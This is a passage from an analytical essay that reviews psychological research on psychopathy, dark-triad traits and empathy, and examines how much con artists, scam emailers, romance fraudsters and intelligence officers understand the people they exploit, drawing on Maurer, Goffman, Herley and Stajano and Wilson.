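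The table shows how the positions above hold up.

| Position | What it relies on | How well it survives |
|---|---|---|
| Nichols | Blair's experiment | Badly, since a later study that removed the incentive to condemn everything found no link with total psychopathy scores |
| Kennett | Showing that Nichols's evidence is compatible with rationalism | Well, though there is now less evidence to answer |
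| Shoemaker | A large emotional deficit that makes people insensitive to moral reasons | Doubtful, because the measured differences are mostly small |
| Levy on tracking moral words | A distinction between knowing a rule and accepting it | Well |
| Levy on plans | Hare's interviews and studies of memory | Badly for con artists |
| Smith | A view about what moral judgment is | Unaffected, but it doesn't tell us what psychopaths know |
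| Hills | A definition of moral understanding | Unaffected, for the same reason |

The positions that hold up best are therefore those that depend least on facts about psychopaths, so those facts don't settle whether someone can understand a value without being moved by it. *Narrative approaches to the morality of persons with antisocial personalities* (2025) similarly reports that many philosophers now agree that laboratory research leaves open whether psychopaths are morally responsible.

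Philosophers were partly at fault, but reviews of the research were also misleading. In Nautilus' *What We Still Get Wrong About Psychopaths*, Larsen describes a study he did with Jalava, Griffiths and Emma Alcott, which examined research on brain structure in psychopathy. They found 38 experiments with 791 results, 64% of which were not statistically significant. But in 45 reviews of the field, null findings made up on average only 9% of the results mentioned, and 19 reviews mentioned no null findings at all. Even a philosopher who read the reviews carefully would have come away with the wrong impression of the evidence.

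Counting null results has its own problems, and chance alone would normally make far fewer than 36% of results significant. Larsen answers that the significant effects often pointed in opposite directions, and that drug use, medication or head injuries might explain them.

A writer can also choose findings that make psychopaths look normal. Sackris argues that the brain has no separate capacity for moral judgment, so it would be very hard for psychopathy to disable moral judgment alone. This is a good objection to the idea of a broken moral faculty. But even if a person makes moral judgments with the same general abilities he uses for everything else, he could misjudge how bad it is to threaten people if he feels little fear himself.

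### Which feelings are missing?

Psychopaths want plenty of things, so in general they must have something to compare other people's values with, although Cleckley said his patient had nothing. By contrast, Larsen points out that in the rare cases where people lose all emotion, they stop speaking and moving, apparently because they no longer want anything.

The missing responses may be fairly specific. An older review, *Empathic dysfunction in psychopathic individuals* (Blair, 2007), reported that psychopathic people had trouble with other people's fear and sadness, and possibly disgust. In studies that measured skin sweating, which increases with emotional arousal, adults with psychopathy and children with psychopathic tendencies responded less than others to sad faces but fairly normally to an angry one. At the time, no study had found that they had difficulty with angry, happy or surprised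 expressions.

The pattern may be less clear-cut, since a 2012 meta-analysis by Amy Dawel and colleagues found that psychopathy was associated with trouble recognising a wider range of emotions, including positive ones. Recognising an expression is also different from having the feeling. Still, the results of Cardinale and Marsh's first study are consistent with Blair's review. They asked how acceptable it was to make people angry, disgusted, afraid, happy or sad, and only the answers about fear were clearly related to psychopathic traits. Answers about sadness were related in one analysis but not in a simple correlation.

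If some responses are intact, simulation should work for some values and fail for others. A grandiose man knows what it is like to be proud, to want something badly, to be angry at an insult and to lose face. He can use this to understand why the widow insists on paying her own way, or why she resigned from a committee after someone corrected her in public. He may have much less experience to draw on in understanding her grief, her loyalty to her friends, or the guilt she would feel about breaking a promise. Nobody seems to have tested this prediction directly for guilt, loyalty or grief.

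Someone who isn't moved by a value might still understand it as a version of something he does know. Loyalty could look to him like an exchange of favours, and guilt like the fear of getting caught. These substitutes would often let him predict people's behaviour correctly, because loyal people return favours and guilty people often worry about getting caught.

But they would not work when he goes after the savings. The widow promised her husband never to touch them, and he is dead. Nobody else heard the promise, so nobody can catch her breaking it. If the swindler thinks guilt is fear of getting caught, he will expect her to sign, and he won't understand why she refuses. If he has met other widows and learned that promises to the dead are often the last ones people break, he could still predict her refusal, and perhaps even explain it, without ever having felt what stops her.

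## Are manipulative people in general better at reading others?

A swindler who expects the widow to sign because she won't be caught has misread her, but plenty of swindlers do get the signature. Psychologists who study manipulative personalities write in The Conversation's *Dark empaths* that to manipulate others you must have "at least some capacity to understand them". That is surely right, but neither this nor the swindlers' success shows that manipulators understand people better than others do.

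On average, manipulative people are not better at reading others. People who score high on Machiavellianism or psychopathy rate their own understanding of others slightly below average and do somewhat worse on tests of emotional intelligence. Manipulative people do sometimes succeed in choosing victims, getting out of prison or negotiating favorable terms. But these things require very little knowledge of the other person's values, and their success usually has simpler explanations.

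### The average manipulator

*Cold hearts and dark minds* (Shukla and Upadhyay, 2025) pooled 14 questionnaire studies of the dark triad and empathy, with 5,328 participants, none of them patients. *The relationship between emotional intelligence and the dark triad personality traits* (Miao, Humphrey and colleagues, 2018) pooled 38 studies of emotional intelligence, roughly the ability to recognise, use and manage emotions in oneself and others. Some of those studies gave people tests with right and wrong answers, and others asked people to rate themselves.

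| Trait | Cognitive empathy (self-rated) | Affective empathy (self-rated) | Emotional intelligence (tests) | Emotional intelligence (self-rated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissism | 0.06 (not significant) | −0.13 | −0.10 (not significant) | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Machiavellianism | −0.09 | −0.29 | −0.31 | −0.27 |
| Psychopathy | −0.23 | −0.35 | −0.21 | −0.16 |

(Miao and colleagues corrected their correlations for measurement error, which makes them larger, so the last two columns aren't strictly comparable with the first two.)

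All four numbers in the row for Machiavellianism, the trait closest to calculated manipulation, are negative, whereas we would expect positive numbers if manipulators owed their success to superior insight. The correlation with cognitive empathy is tiny, accounting for less than 1% of the variation, so Machiavellian people see themselves as about as good as others at understanding people. They report a much clearer deficit in sharing others' feelings.

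The −0.23 correlation between psychopathy and cognitive empathy is uncertain because the 11 correlations behind it range from −0.04 to −0.57. The most extreme comes from a 2019 study of 733 people by March, who had found −0.04 two years earlier, working with a co-author and using a similar empathy questionnaire. The other ten average about −0.18. Shukla and Upadhyay calculate that the true correlation in a new study could plausibly lie between −0.64 and 0.18. Even −0.18 would be a slightly larger deficit than Song and colleagues found on tasks with right and wrong answers, so people with psychopathic traits don't seem to exaggerate how well they understand others.

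Narcissistic people may well overestimate how well they read others. PsyPost's *Narcissists report high emotional intelligence but perform worse on objective tests* describes a study with that result. Mullins-Nelson and colleagues found something similar in a study of 174 students. They were interested in the "successful psychopath", someone with psychopathic traits who stays out of prison, perhaps thanks to good social skills. One part of their questionnaire combined fearlessness, social confidence, calm under stress and coldheartedness. Students who scored high on it said they took other people's perspectives slightly more often (a correlation of 0.16), but they were no better at naming the emotions in photographs of faces (0.05). This is consistent with these students being more confident than perceptive, though naming emotions in faces is only a small part of understanding someone.

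Miao and colleagues conclude that their results should dispel the idea of a clear, positive link between emotional intelligence and the dark triad. *The dark tetrad and trait emotional intelligence* (Fino, Popușoi and colleagues, 2023) reports that a later meta-analysis by Michels and Schulze (2021) also found generally negative relationships.

This is good evidence that manipulative people aren't typically gifted at reading others, but the negative correlations don't necessarily show a serious handicap, for two reasons. First, emotional intelligence includes more than reading people. A test may ask what would make a sad friend feel better, and someone with a "theory of nasty minds" could get that wrong and still be good at manipulation. Second, the size of the correlation depends heavily on how researchers measure the traits. For psychopathy, it was −0.43 with the Dirty Dozen, a 12-question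 form covering the whole dark triad, but only −0.03 with Hare's checklist.

O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues (2013) pooled 48 samples in *A meta-analytic review of the Dark Triad–intelligence connection* and found no consistent relationship between general intelligence and narcissism, Machiavellianism or psychopathy. They found little support for the "evil genius" hypothesis that manipulative people are more intelligent, or for the opposite idea that people turn to manipulation to make up for low intelligence. Social intelligence would be more relevant to reading others, but *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, another meta-analysis, reports that there is almost no evidence on how it relates to these traits.

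### Dark empaths

The correlations above could look much the same if one manipulator in ten read people brilliantly and the rest read them rather badly. In *The Dark Empath*, Heym, Kibowski and colleagues looked for such a minority among 991 students and online volunteers. Each participant's questionnaires produced eight scores, three for the dark triad and five for different aspects of empathy.

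The researchers then used latent profile analysis, which assumes that a sample is a mixture of hidden groups, each with its own average on every score. The researcher chooses a number of groups, and the computer finds the averages that would make the data most probable and estimates how likely each person is to belong to each group. The researcher repeats this for different numbers of groups and picks the number that describes the data best without needless complexity.

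Heym and colleagues divided participants into four groups. About 13% had high dark traits and low empathy, the combination one would expect from the correlations. Another 19%, whom the researchers named dark empaths, had high dark traits and high empathy. The rest had lower dark traits, with either high empathy (33%) or average empathy (34%).

The researchers chose four groups partly for practical reasons. One statistical test favoured five, but the fifth group would have contained only 1.8% of the participants, too few for later analyses. The measure of fit that the researchers call the most robust kept improving up to six groups, the most they tried. That is a reason to suspect that the method was dividing a continuous range of people into convenient groups, as clothing sizes do.

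A bigger problem for judging skill is that participants rated their own empathy, and the study never tested whether they could read other people. A narcissistic man may rate his empathy highly because he thinks he is good at most things, and narcissism is one of the dark traits used to form the groups. Someone who tends to agree with any statement could also score high on both dark traits and empathy. So a person could be classed as a dark empath without being perceptive.

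Even if the dark empaths described themselves accurately, they don't understand others coldly, because they also reported high affective empathy. They resemble the swindler who had lost his own wife more than the one who feels nothing. They also reported less indirect aggression than the group with dark traits and low empathy. Their average score for making others feel guilty was 10.3, compared with 17.5 in that group and 8.4 among people with low dark traits and average empathy. A gifted emotional manipulator should be good at making people feel guilty. But only 31 dark empaths answered these questions, and a subtle manipulator might not admit to doing this or even notice it.

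Galán, Gerber and colleagues (2026), in *Dark Empaths and Intimate Partner Violence*, found a group closer to the popular image of manipulators. They surveyed 324 people, mostly women living in Spain, and added sadism to the dark traits they measured. Of the 102 people in the two groups with high dark traits, 88 had low empathy and only 14 had high cognitive empathy. Those 14 reported the most monitoring and control of their partners online, such as checking when a partner had last used an app, but the difference from the other 88 was not statistically significant. People can also monitor a partner this way without understanding them. Galán and colleagues call the "dark empath" label provisional and acknowledge that they didn't measure whether anyone used empathy to find a partner's weaknesses.

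The groups researchers find also depend on what they measure. *The Sociable and the Deviant* (2025) combined the dark triad with a broad personality questionnaire in three studies totaling 792 people and found five profiles, including a "dark social recluse" and a "social narcissist". In *Emotional intelligence and the dark triad*, Haag, Poirier and Bellinghausen (2024) instead grouped 231 French managers by demonstrated skill, using a test of emotional intelligence, and found two profiles. The managers who processed emotions more fully were less Machiavellian. The study couldn't have identified a separate group of dark empaths, because it didn't use dark traits to form the groups, but it found no sign that skilled readers of people tend to be manipulative.

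Skill could still make a manipulative person more dangerous. In *Is there a ‘‘dark intelligence’’?*, Nagler, Reiter and colleagues surveyed 594 people and found that the link between emotional intelligence and emotional manipulation depended on how narcissistic or psychopathic people were. According to *The Dark Side of Emotion Recognition*, earlier research also suggested that dark traits go with harmful behaviour most strongly in people with high emotional abilities, though most of that research relied on self-ratings. It is unclear how emotional intelligence on its own relates to manipulation. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of the Relationship Between Emotional Intelligence and Emotional Manipulation*, which covered 5,687 people, found a correlation with selfish or hostile manipulation of either 0.10 or −0.16, depending on the questionnaires used.

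Dark traits and the ability to read people are only weakly related, so it would be surprising if no manipulators were skilled at it. To find them, researchers would have to select people who score high on dark traits and do well on demanding tests of reading others, then retest them months later to check that they still do well. Researchers would then have to test whether these people deceive others more successfully than people who score just as high on dark traits but read others badly.

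### Choosing victims, winning parole and bargaining

Laboratory tests might miss a talent that people use only when they have something to gain. A few studies have used tasks closer to real exploitation.

In *Psychopathic Traits and Perceptions of Victim Vulnerability*, Wheeler, Book and Costello (2009) showed 47 male students short videos of 12 people walking, filmed from behind without their knowledge. The researchers had asked the walkers whether anyone had victimised them in the past. The students rated how vulnerable each walker was to being mugged, and those with more psychopathic traits were more accurate. Book, Costello and Camilleri (2013) repeated the experiment with 47 men in a maximum-security prison in Canada. Accuracy was related to Factor 1 of Hare's checklist, which includes charm and callousness. Men with high Factor 1 scores were also more likely to mention how a person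 walked when explaining their ratings.

These results are the best evidence that exploitative people are especially good at reading others, and finding the same pattern in a prison strengthens it. But a study of 47 people has only about a 54% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, and small studies that do find an effect tend to exaggerate it. With only 12 walkers, one or two unusual ones could change the result a lot. Having been a victim also isn't quite the same as being an easy target now.

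Even if the effect is real, a mugger who chooses his victim by her walk doesn't need to know anything about her values. He is looking for someone who seems unlikely to fight back or run away. He could be very good at this without reaching even level one, which is knowing what moves her. The man at the church learns more from the second cup than he could from the way the widow walks, because the cup is a sign of something she cares about.

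*Crime profiles and conditional release performance of psychopathic and non-psychopathic sexual offenders* (Porter, ten Brinke and Wilson, 2009) examined the records of 310 men who had served time in a Canadian prison. Those who scored as psychopathic on Hare's checklist were about two and a half times as likely as the others to get conditional release (supervised release before the end of a sentence), even though they had committed more offences.

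A psychopathic prisoner can persuade a parole board without reading its individual members, though he may do that too. Parole boards want to hear about remorse, completed courses, a place to live and a plan for staying out of trouble, and any prisoner can learn this from a lawyer or a cellmate. Feeling nothing may even help him, because he can rehearse a fluent apology, while a man who feels sick about what he did may stumble over his words. We therefore can't tell from release records how well prisoners understood the people who released them.

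Results in negotiation are more mixed. In *The dark side of negotiation* (Crossley, Woodworth and colleagues, 2016), about 200 students haggled in pairs over concert tickets, either face to face or by computer. Students with more pronounced dark traits did better in person but worse online. They might have used the other student's face and voice to judge how far to push, or relied on charm and pressure that didn't come across in text. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and haggling over a single price requires little knowledge of the other person beyond how far they will move on price.

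A deal with several parts requires more understanding of the other person. Suppose the widow is selling her husband's car. She cares most that the new owner will look after it, and the buyer cares most about the price. If he finds out what matters to her, he can promise to keep the car in the garage and pay a bit less, and both of them will be happier than if they had argued about money alone. To bargain well this way, he has to know what she values and how she ranks those things, which is close to level two.

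*Psychopathic personality traits predict competitive wins and cooperative losses in negotiation* (ten Brinke, Black and colleagues, 2015) compared competitive and cooperative bargaining. People with these traits did better in competitive bargaining but worse in cooperative bargaining, where it would help most to understand what the other side wants. This is weak evidence that they understood less, because someone who reads people well will still do badly at cooperation if they refuse to share information or give anything up.

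### Success without insight

A swindler can make up for poor judgment by trying more people. Suppose a careful swindler wins over 15% of the people he works on but has time for only five, while a careless one wins over 5% and tries forty. The careful swindler has about a 56% chance of finding at least one victim (1 − 0.85⁵), and the careless one has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.95⁴⁰).

Most people couldn't do what the careless swindler does because rejection or guilt would stop them, not because they lack his insight. On average, thirty-eight people will turn him down, some of them angrily, and he has to greet the next person just as warmly. He also has to take a pensioner's savings without feeling so guilty that he stops. A lack of guilt makes this easier but gives him no insight into the people he robs.

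He also benefits because people are bad at spotting lies. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), Bond and DePaulo combined experiments in which more than 24,000 people tried to tell truths from lies without special equipment or training. They were right 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and they recognised only 47% of the lies. The liars were mostly ordinary people with little at stake, so an unremarkable liar can expect people to believe him about half the time.

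People usually have good reason to expect honesty. Serota, Levine and Boster (2010) asked 1,000 American adults how many lies they had told in the past 24 hours. About 60% said none, and roughly 5% told half of all the lies. The widow has probably spent decades in a congregation whose members were honest. To exploit her trust, the swindler needs to be willing to lie to someone who isn't expecting it, but he doesn't have to know why she trusts people.

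Charm may not depend on knowing the target, either. In *Why are narcissists so charming at first sight?*, Back, Schmukle and Egloff (2010) had 73 new students introduce themselves briefly to one another and rate how much they liked each person. The more narcissistic students were more popular, partly because of their clothes, confident manner and humour. These students had only just met their classmates, so they couldn't have tailored any of this to what each one valued.

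We also tend to hear about manipulators who succeed, at least for a while, because documentaries rarely cover people who get caught early and lose their jobs. Miao and colleagues cite meta-analyses in which people high in Machiavellianism or psychopathy performed worse at work.

Whether a successful fraud is evidence of insight depends on what else we know about it. The widow's friends might start out thinking that a man is equally likely to be the careful swindler or the careless one. If they then learn only that he has found a victim, they should lean towards the careless one, who is more likely to find somebody. If they learn that he succeeded with the first person he approached, the careful swindler becomes three times as likely as the careless one, because his chance of succeeding on the first try is 15% rather than 5%. Even then, he may have picked her because she looked lonely, or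 she may have been ready to believe anyone from her church.

We would have much better evidence that a swindler can read his victim if he won over someone who had turned down several others, using a story that would have failed on her neighbour, and then kept her trust when something happened that he hadn't planned for. None of the studies of students or prisoners looked for this. The best place to look is among people who defraud others for a living, since some spend months on a single victim.

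## What do con artists know about their victims?

Con artists have persuaded strangers to hand them money, which researchers never asked students and prisoners to do. A con artist has to succeed at this to stay in business, whatever his personality, so his career is evidence about how much understanding exploitation requires. It is weaker evidence about whether someone can understand without caring, because nobody has measured how much con artists care. Some con artists are probably psychopaths, but researchers have tested few of them, and prison is a poor place to look for the best ones. Maurer (1940) wrote in *The Big Con* that few good confidence men ever stood trial and even fewer served a full sentence.

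Most frauds seem to require level one (knowing what moves a person) and a little of level two (predicting what she chooses when her values conflict). The best evidence of deeper understanding comes from con men who worked on one victim for weeks or consoled him afterwards, but most of it is con men's own accounts of themselves. Other fraudsters succeed with almost no understanding of their victims, by approaching so many people that they can rely on the susceptible ones to respond.

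### The big con

The linguist David Maurer studied criminal slang and got to know confidence men by talking to them. Their most profitable games, the "big cons", flourished in the United States in the early twentieth century. One gang member befriended a well-off stranger (the "mark") and introduced him to a partner, who showed him a dishonest way to make money, such as betting on a horse race that had already finished. They let the mark win, worked out how much money he could raise, and sent him home to fetch it. He then lost it all in a fake betting shop or broker's office full of accomplices.

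Maurer divides the big con into ten steps, and two of them seem to require knowledge of the particular victim. In one, the gang had to determine exactly how much he would invest. A man with $50,000 might refuse to risk more than a fifth of it, or he might borrow from his friends and embezzle from his employer as well. To predict this, the gang had to know how he ranked profit against security and his good name, which is level two.

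A gang took a risk when it sent a victim home, because he might spend days with his wife and his banker and have second thoughts. If the gang could tell which men would come back, it understood them fairly well. In a passage quoted in biblio-excerptise, a set of online book notes, Maurer says that the partner who handled the victim needed "a superb knowledge of psychology" to control him for days or weeks.

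The same notes quote Maurer as calling these games "carefully rehearsed plays", and a good script could work even when the con man knew little about the mark. In an earlier game called the fight store, a con man posed as the ill-treated secretary of a millionaire who bet on his own boxer. He told the mark that the boxer had agreed to lose and that he needed someone with money to bet against his employer. In the sixth round, the boxer who was supposed to lose hit his opponent over the heart. The opponent fell, blood spurting from his mouth, and a fake doctor pronounced him dead. Prize fighting was illegal in most states, so everyone hurried out of town to avoid arrest as accessories to manslaughter.

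The mark wanted his money back, but he wanted even more to stay out of prison. The gang correctly predicted that he would resolve this conflict by running. They didn't need to know whether he was brave or timid, because they had arranged things so that almost anyone would run. So although their prediction looks like level two, it didn't require that much knowledge of him.

Nobody knows how many marks went home to get their money and then changed their minds. Maurer relied on competent professionals, who had every reason to tell him about their successes. To protect people, he changed details and sometimes credited an episode to the wrong man. Luc Sante, who wrote the introduction to a later edition, reports that Maurer asked in his will for his archive to be destroyed, so later researchers can't check the stories against his notes. One of Maurer's informants boasted that Florida had once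 been so thick with marks that you had to kick them out of the way. If marks were anywhere near that common, a con man who misjudged one traveller could move on to the next.

Court records have a similar bias, since a target who loses no money has little reason to sue. They also leave out most successful cons. Con men and police officials told Maurer that roughly 90% of victims never complained.

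### Consoling the victim

Some victims wanted to complain, so one of the gang might stay behind to calm the victim down, which con men called "cooling the mark out". In *On Cooling the Mark Out*, the sociologist Erving Goffman (1952) argued that victims were angry about more than the money. Many thought of themselves as shrewd and had joined the scheme partly to prove to themselves that they could make money quickly, so losing proved to them that they were not shrewd. The "cooler" had to offer the victim a new way to see and judge himself that he could accept.

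Suppose the mark is a grocer who has believed for twenty years that he could have been a financier. The cooler might tell him that professional brokers lose money this way, or that most men would never have had the nerve to bet so much. The same remark might comfort one grocer but make another angrier because he takes it to mean he was reckless. To choose well, the cooler has to know why the loss hurts this man and predict how he will react to a description of it he has never heard. This comes closer to level three than anything in the big con itself, though it concerns only one value, the man's pride in his judgment.

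Goffman doesn't describe any particular cooler consoling a mark. He uses the con game as a model for how employers, restaurants and reluctant fiancées let people down gently, and many of the methods he lists would work on almost anyone. The cooler can let the mark shout until he runs out of energy, or hint that there is a slight chance of getting the money back. The gang's games also tended to attract men who thought they were shrewd, so a cooler could probably reuse much of the same speech. Many marks needed no consoling to keep quiet, because going to the police meant admitting that they had tried to cheat someone and been fooled.

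Goffman also doubts that con men are completely indifferent. He says a con man avoids remorse by telling himself that the mark is a fool and not quite a full person, someone who wanted illegal gains but was neither decent enough to admit it nor able to get them. Goffman thinks cooling people out is distasteful work because it is hard to ignore suffering up close. If he is right, some con men cared a little and had to talk themselves out of it, so they aren't the clear examples of understanding without caring that people often take con artists to be.

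Con men's excuses may also have made them worse judges of character. A con man who tells himself that every mark is a greedy fool could easily miss the pride that, according to Goffman, led the victim to take part.

### A mistaken theory that works

Con men had a maxim about their victims, "You can't cheat an honest man", which Maurer accepts as the principle behind all confidence games. It is not true of people in general. *Understanding Scam Victims* (Stajano and Wilson, 2011) describes a scam in which a man posing as a police officer asks a jeweller for a necklace and some cash as evidence. The jeweller hands them over because he respects the police. Other victims lose money because they stop to help a stranger.

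The old con men probably believed the maxim because their games attracted dishonest people, so they met few honest ones at work. It also let them blame their victims. They made fortunes even though the maxim was partly wrong, so a fraudster's success doesn't show that he understands why people trust him.

Stajano and Wilson based their article on *The Real Hustle*, a BBC television series that Wilson co-presented. The presenters researched common British scams, carried out hundreds of them on unsuspecting people in front of hidden cameras, and then gave the money back. Stajano and Wilson drew seven principles from these scams.

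| Principle | What the fraudster relies on |
|---|---|
| Distraction | People overlook whatever they aren't paying attention to |
| Social compliance | People obey those who seem to have authority |
| Herd | People relax when everyone around them takes the same risk |
| Dishonesty | People who have done something shady don't go to the police |
| Kindness | Most people like to help |
| Need and greed | People don't question an offer of something they badly want |
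| Time | People think less carefully in a hurry |

None of these principles is about a particular individual. Stajano and Wilson say that to con someone, "all we need to know is what they want", which is almost a definition of level one. They found that their principles substantially agreed with the results of two earlier projects that used quite different methods. The psychologist Robert Cialdini had studied salespeople undercover, and Lea and colleagues had interviewed victims of postal scams and analysed the wording of fraudulent letters.

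A fraudster may understand a victim's beliefs much better than her values. In three-card monte, the operator shows the mark three cards, moves them around face down and invites him to bet on which one wins. While the operator pretends to look away, an accomplice bends a corner of the winning card. The mark now believes that he can't lose and that the operator doesn't know about the bend. The operator then secretly straightens that card and bends a losing one. This trick exploits a second-order false belief, since the mark is wrong about what the operator knows. But the operator only has to know one thing about the mark's values, which is that he wants to win money. The operator may not be thinking about the mark's beliefs either, since he has done the same trick hundreds of times.

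The series wasn't a controlled experiment, as Stajano and Wilson acknowledge, and its scams had to make good television. It does show that people could repeatedly take money from victims they had just met, but we can't tell from it whether a fraud that lasts six months requires knowing more about the victim.

### Letting victims select themselves

In a well-known email scam, a supposed Nigerian official asks for help moving millions of dollars out of the country. Anyone who agrees is told to pay a fee first, and then another. Cormac Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, asked why the senders don't name a less notorious country. On one website that collects scam emails, 51% of the messages mentioned Nigeria as the source of the money, and another 34% mentioned some other West African country.

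According to Herley, an absurd opening email saves the fraudster money because it puts off most of the people who would write back for a while and then realise it is a scam. Sending a million emails costs almost nothing, but the fraudster has to spend hours corresponding with the people who reply, and he loses money on those who back out.

Suppose a scammer emails 1,000,000 people, 100 of whom would pay him $2,000 each, and answering each reply costs him $20 of effort. An implausible message loses half of the payers but also nearly all of the people who would reply and never pay.

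| | Implausible message | Plausible message |
|---|---|---|
| Replies from people who would pay | 50 | 100 |
| Replies from people who wouldn't | 1,000 | 49,995 |
| Income | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Cost of dealing with replies | $21,000 | $1,001,900 |
| Profit | $79,000 | −$801,900 |

At these prices, he breaks even if one in every 100 people who reply pays. About one in 21 pays after replying to the implausible message, and about one in 500 after replying to the plausible one.

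The fraudster has selected 50 victims without learning anything about them, because each recipient decided whether to answer his story. He doesn't need to understand why this works either. If fraudsters copy one another's emails, and those who use plausible ones go broke, the absurd emails will spread even if nobody designed them to filter recipients.

A fraudster who was a good judge of people could also send the plausible message and sort the replies himself. If this cost him an extra dollar per reply, and he kept 90 of the payers and only 500 of the others, he would make $118,105, more than he gets from the implausible message. But he would have to recognise 99% of the time-wasters from a single email.

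Herley explains why fraudsters can rarely become this good. They would have to study many victims to learn what victims have in common, and when victims are rare, they often run out of money first. If one person in 1,000 would pay and each attempt costs $20, a fraudster who starts with $10,000 has about a 60% chance of spending it all before he finds a victim.

The filter is worth having only because replying is expensive. In the example, the plausible message becomes the better choice once a reply costs less than about $2.04, as it might if a language model wrote the replies.

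Herley's argument is a mathematical model that he didn't test on fraudsters' records. Some fraudsters may mention Nigeria out of habit. The model covers only the choice of victims, and Herley says the rest of the scam takes inventiveness and skill in manipulation. But the people who respond to such an opening are unusually easy to manipulate. Some are greedy. Others, as Stajano and Wilson point out, are close to bankruptcy or need major surgery, and the email looks like an answer to their prayers. The fraudster can make them all the same offer without knowing their very different reasons for wanting the money.

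### Fraud within a community

Affinity fraud, such as the swindle at the widow's church, looks like better evidence of deep understanding. A man who grew up in a church knows why its members tithe, which elder they listen to, and how they would feel about suing one of their own. He may have reached level three for the values they all share. But he could have learned all this as a child, along with everyone else in the congregation, and still be poor at reading people.

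A con artist may not need to know what his victims care about to defraud them. Bernard Madoff, whose investment fraud collapsed in 2008, took money from many Jewish charities and from wealthy people who knew one another socially. These investors could see that he was one of them and that people they respected had already invested. Stajano and Wilson call this the herd principle, and it works whether or not the swindler knows what any particular investor cares about.

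An affinity fraudster may understand his victims deeply and make little use of that understanding. An outsider who passed as a member for years would be a more convincing case, because he would have to respond as a member would to funerals, quarrels and changes of pastor that he hadn't rehearsed for, without a member's upbringing to rely on.

### Romance fraud and its scripts

In a romance fraud, someone poses online as an admirer, writes to the victim for weeks or months, and then claims to need money for an emergency or recommends an investment. By then, the victim may have told him about her divorce, her children and her fears. A con man on a train in 1910 would rarely have known this much about a mark. The romance fraudster also has to deal with events he doesn't control, such as the victim's daughter becoming suspicious. If exploiting someone for a long time requires understanding them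 deeply, romance fraudsters should have that understanding.

However, he may be sending the same messages to a dozen other people. Large fraud operations, many of them in Southeast Asia, give their workers prepared messages and life stories. A worker with a good script only has to fill in the gaps. If the victim mentions she is a widow, he says his wife has died too, and if she loves dogs, he sends her a picture of one. He can do this at level one. When she says something the script doesn't cover, he can change the subject or blame a bad connection.

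Victims may also explain away a con artist's mistakes. *Con artist terminology* (2021), a blog post about the stages of a con, says that the con artist establishes rapport before proposing any scheme. By the time things look doubtful, victims have often invested so much that they do most of the persuading themselves. A woman who hopes to marry her correspondent may decide that he forgot her son's name because he was tired. In that case, he can get by with knowing less about her as the relationship goes on.

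If a victim doesn't notice that a different worker has started writing to her, that would be a sign that the scammers' knowledge of her is shallow, because everything they need to know fits in the first worker's notes. Someone who tried to take over one of her real friendships from a page of notes would probably be found out within a week.

Fraud now brings in enough money to pay for close attention to victims. According to IC3, the FBI's centre for reports of internet crime, Americans reported losing $929 million to confidence and romance fraud in 2025 and $8.6 billion to investment fraud. (A courtship that ends in a fake investment could fall under either heading.) HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* puts the total for online fraud of all kinds at over $17.7 billion, from about 453,000 complaints. The average is about $39,000 per complaint,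 though a few huge losses probably raise it a lot. For that sum, a fraudster could afford to spend months getting to know one person, or he could spend them sending the same script to more people. The figures don't show which he does, and they leave out victims who never complained.

### Recruiting an informant

Intelligence officers have less choice of target than most fraudsters. If only three people have access to a secret, an officer can't email a million others and wait for replies. He has to win over one of the three, and he may go to prison if he misjudges the person he approaches.

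Randy Burkett's *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment* (2013), an article in the CIA's journal, reproduces the advice that American officers received in the Second World War. Before approaching someone, they were to "get to know your man", including his interests, weaknesses, character, religion and politics. They were then to choose an appeal that suited him, such as a religious one for a priest. They were also to test his reactions with half-suggestions and leave themselves a way out if he refused. The last instruction, in capital letters, was not to try to buy people.

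An officer also needs more from his informant than a fraudster needs from a victim. The informant may have to keep a dangerous secret for years, with plenty of time to wonder whether it is worth it. Burkett says that people who spy because of threats tend to be resentful and do only enough to avoid punishment. So the officer has reason to learn what his informant will still accept after thinking it over. That is closer to level four than anything a fraudster needs, but it falls short because the officer only has to keep the informant willing, and he may do that by hiding facts that would change the informant's mind.

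Burkett thinks officers often misread people because their training reduces every motive to money, ideology, compromise (blackmail) or ego. His main example is Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1985. Ames was facing bankruptcy and offered information for $50,000, intending to do it only once. Victor Cherkashin of the KGB paid him, then told him that the Soviets' only concern was his safety and asked how they could protect him without knowing which CIA informants inside the KGB might expose him. Ames wrote down a list of names.

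An officer who saw only that Ames needed money would probably have offered him more. Cherkashin saw that Ames's fear of discovery could overcome his wish to stop after one sale, which is a good example of level two. But the story comes from Cherkashin's own memoir, and he had little reason to play down his skill. Ames had also volunteered, like the people who answer the Nigerian email, so Cherkashin hadn't had to pick him out or persuade him to betray anyone in the first place.

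Burkett recommends studying the individual more closely, but he also wants officers to learn Cialdini's six principles of influence, such as that people return favours and try to act consistently with what they have already done. Stajano and Wilson say that all of Cialdini's principles apply to scams. Officers seem to combine knowledge of one person with the same general psychology that street hustlers use on anyone who walks past.

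### Time and the cost of failure

Romance fraud lasts longer than the big con, but the descriptions suggest that the romance fraudster often needs to know less about his victim than the big-con man did. Longer exploitation therefore doesn't seem to require more understanding.

| Case | Time spent on one person | Cost of failing with that person | Level the method seems to require |
|---|---|---|---|
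| Three-card monte | Minutes | Almost nothing | One, and only for people in general |
| Nigerian email | As long as the victim keeps replying | Some wasted effort | One |
| Romance fraud from a script | Weeks or months | Small, if he is writing to many others | One, with some of two |
| Affinity fraud | Often years | Possible exposure to the whole community | One or two, though an insider may have three |
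| Big con | Days or weeks | The work of a large cast, and perhaps a complaint | Two |
| Consoling the mark | The period after the loss | A complaint to the police | Two, and perhaps three for his pride |
| Recruiting an informant | Long enough to study him first, then often years | Prison, or the loss of the only source | Two, and perhaps three |

How much con artists learn about a victim seems to depend more on what they would lose by failing than on time. A big con used a furnished office and sometimes several dozen accomplices, so the gang had good reason to investigate a man before bringing him there. A romance fraudster loses little when one of his correspondents stops answering.

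This comparison is rough. I placed each case by how much knowledge the method appears to require, and a particular fraudster may know far more. People also described these methods for different purposes. A retired con man or spy has more reason to advertise his insight than a worker copying messages from a script.

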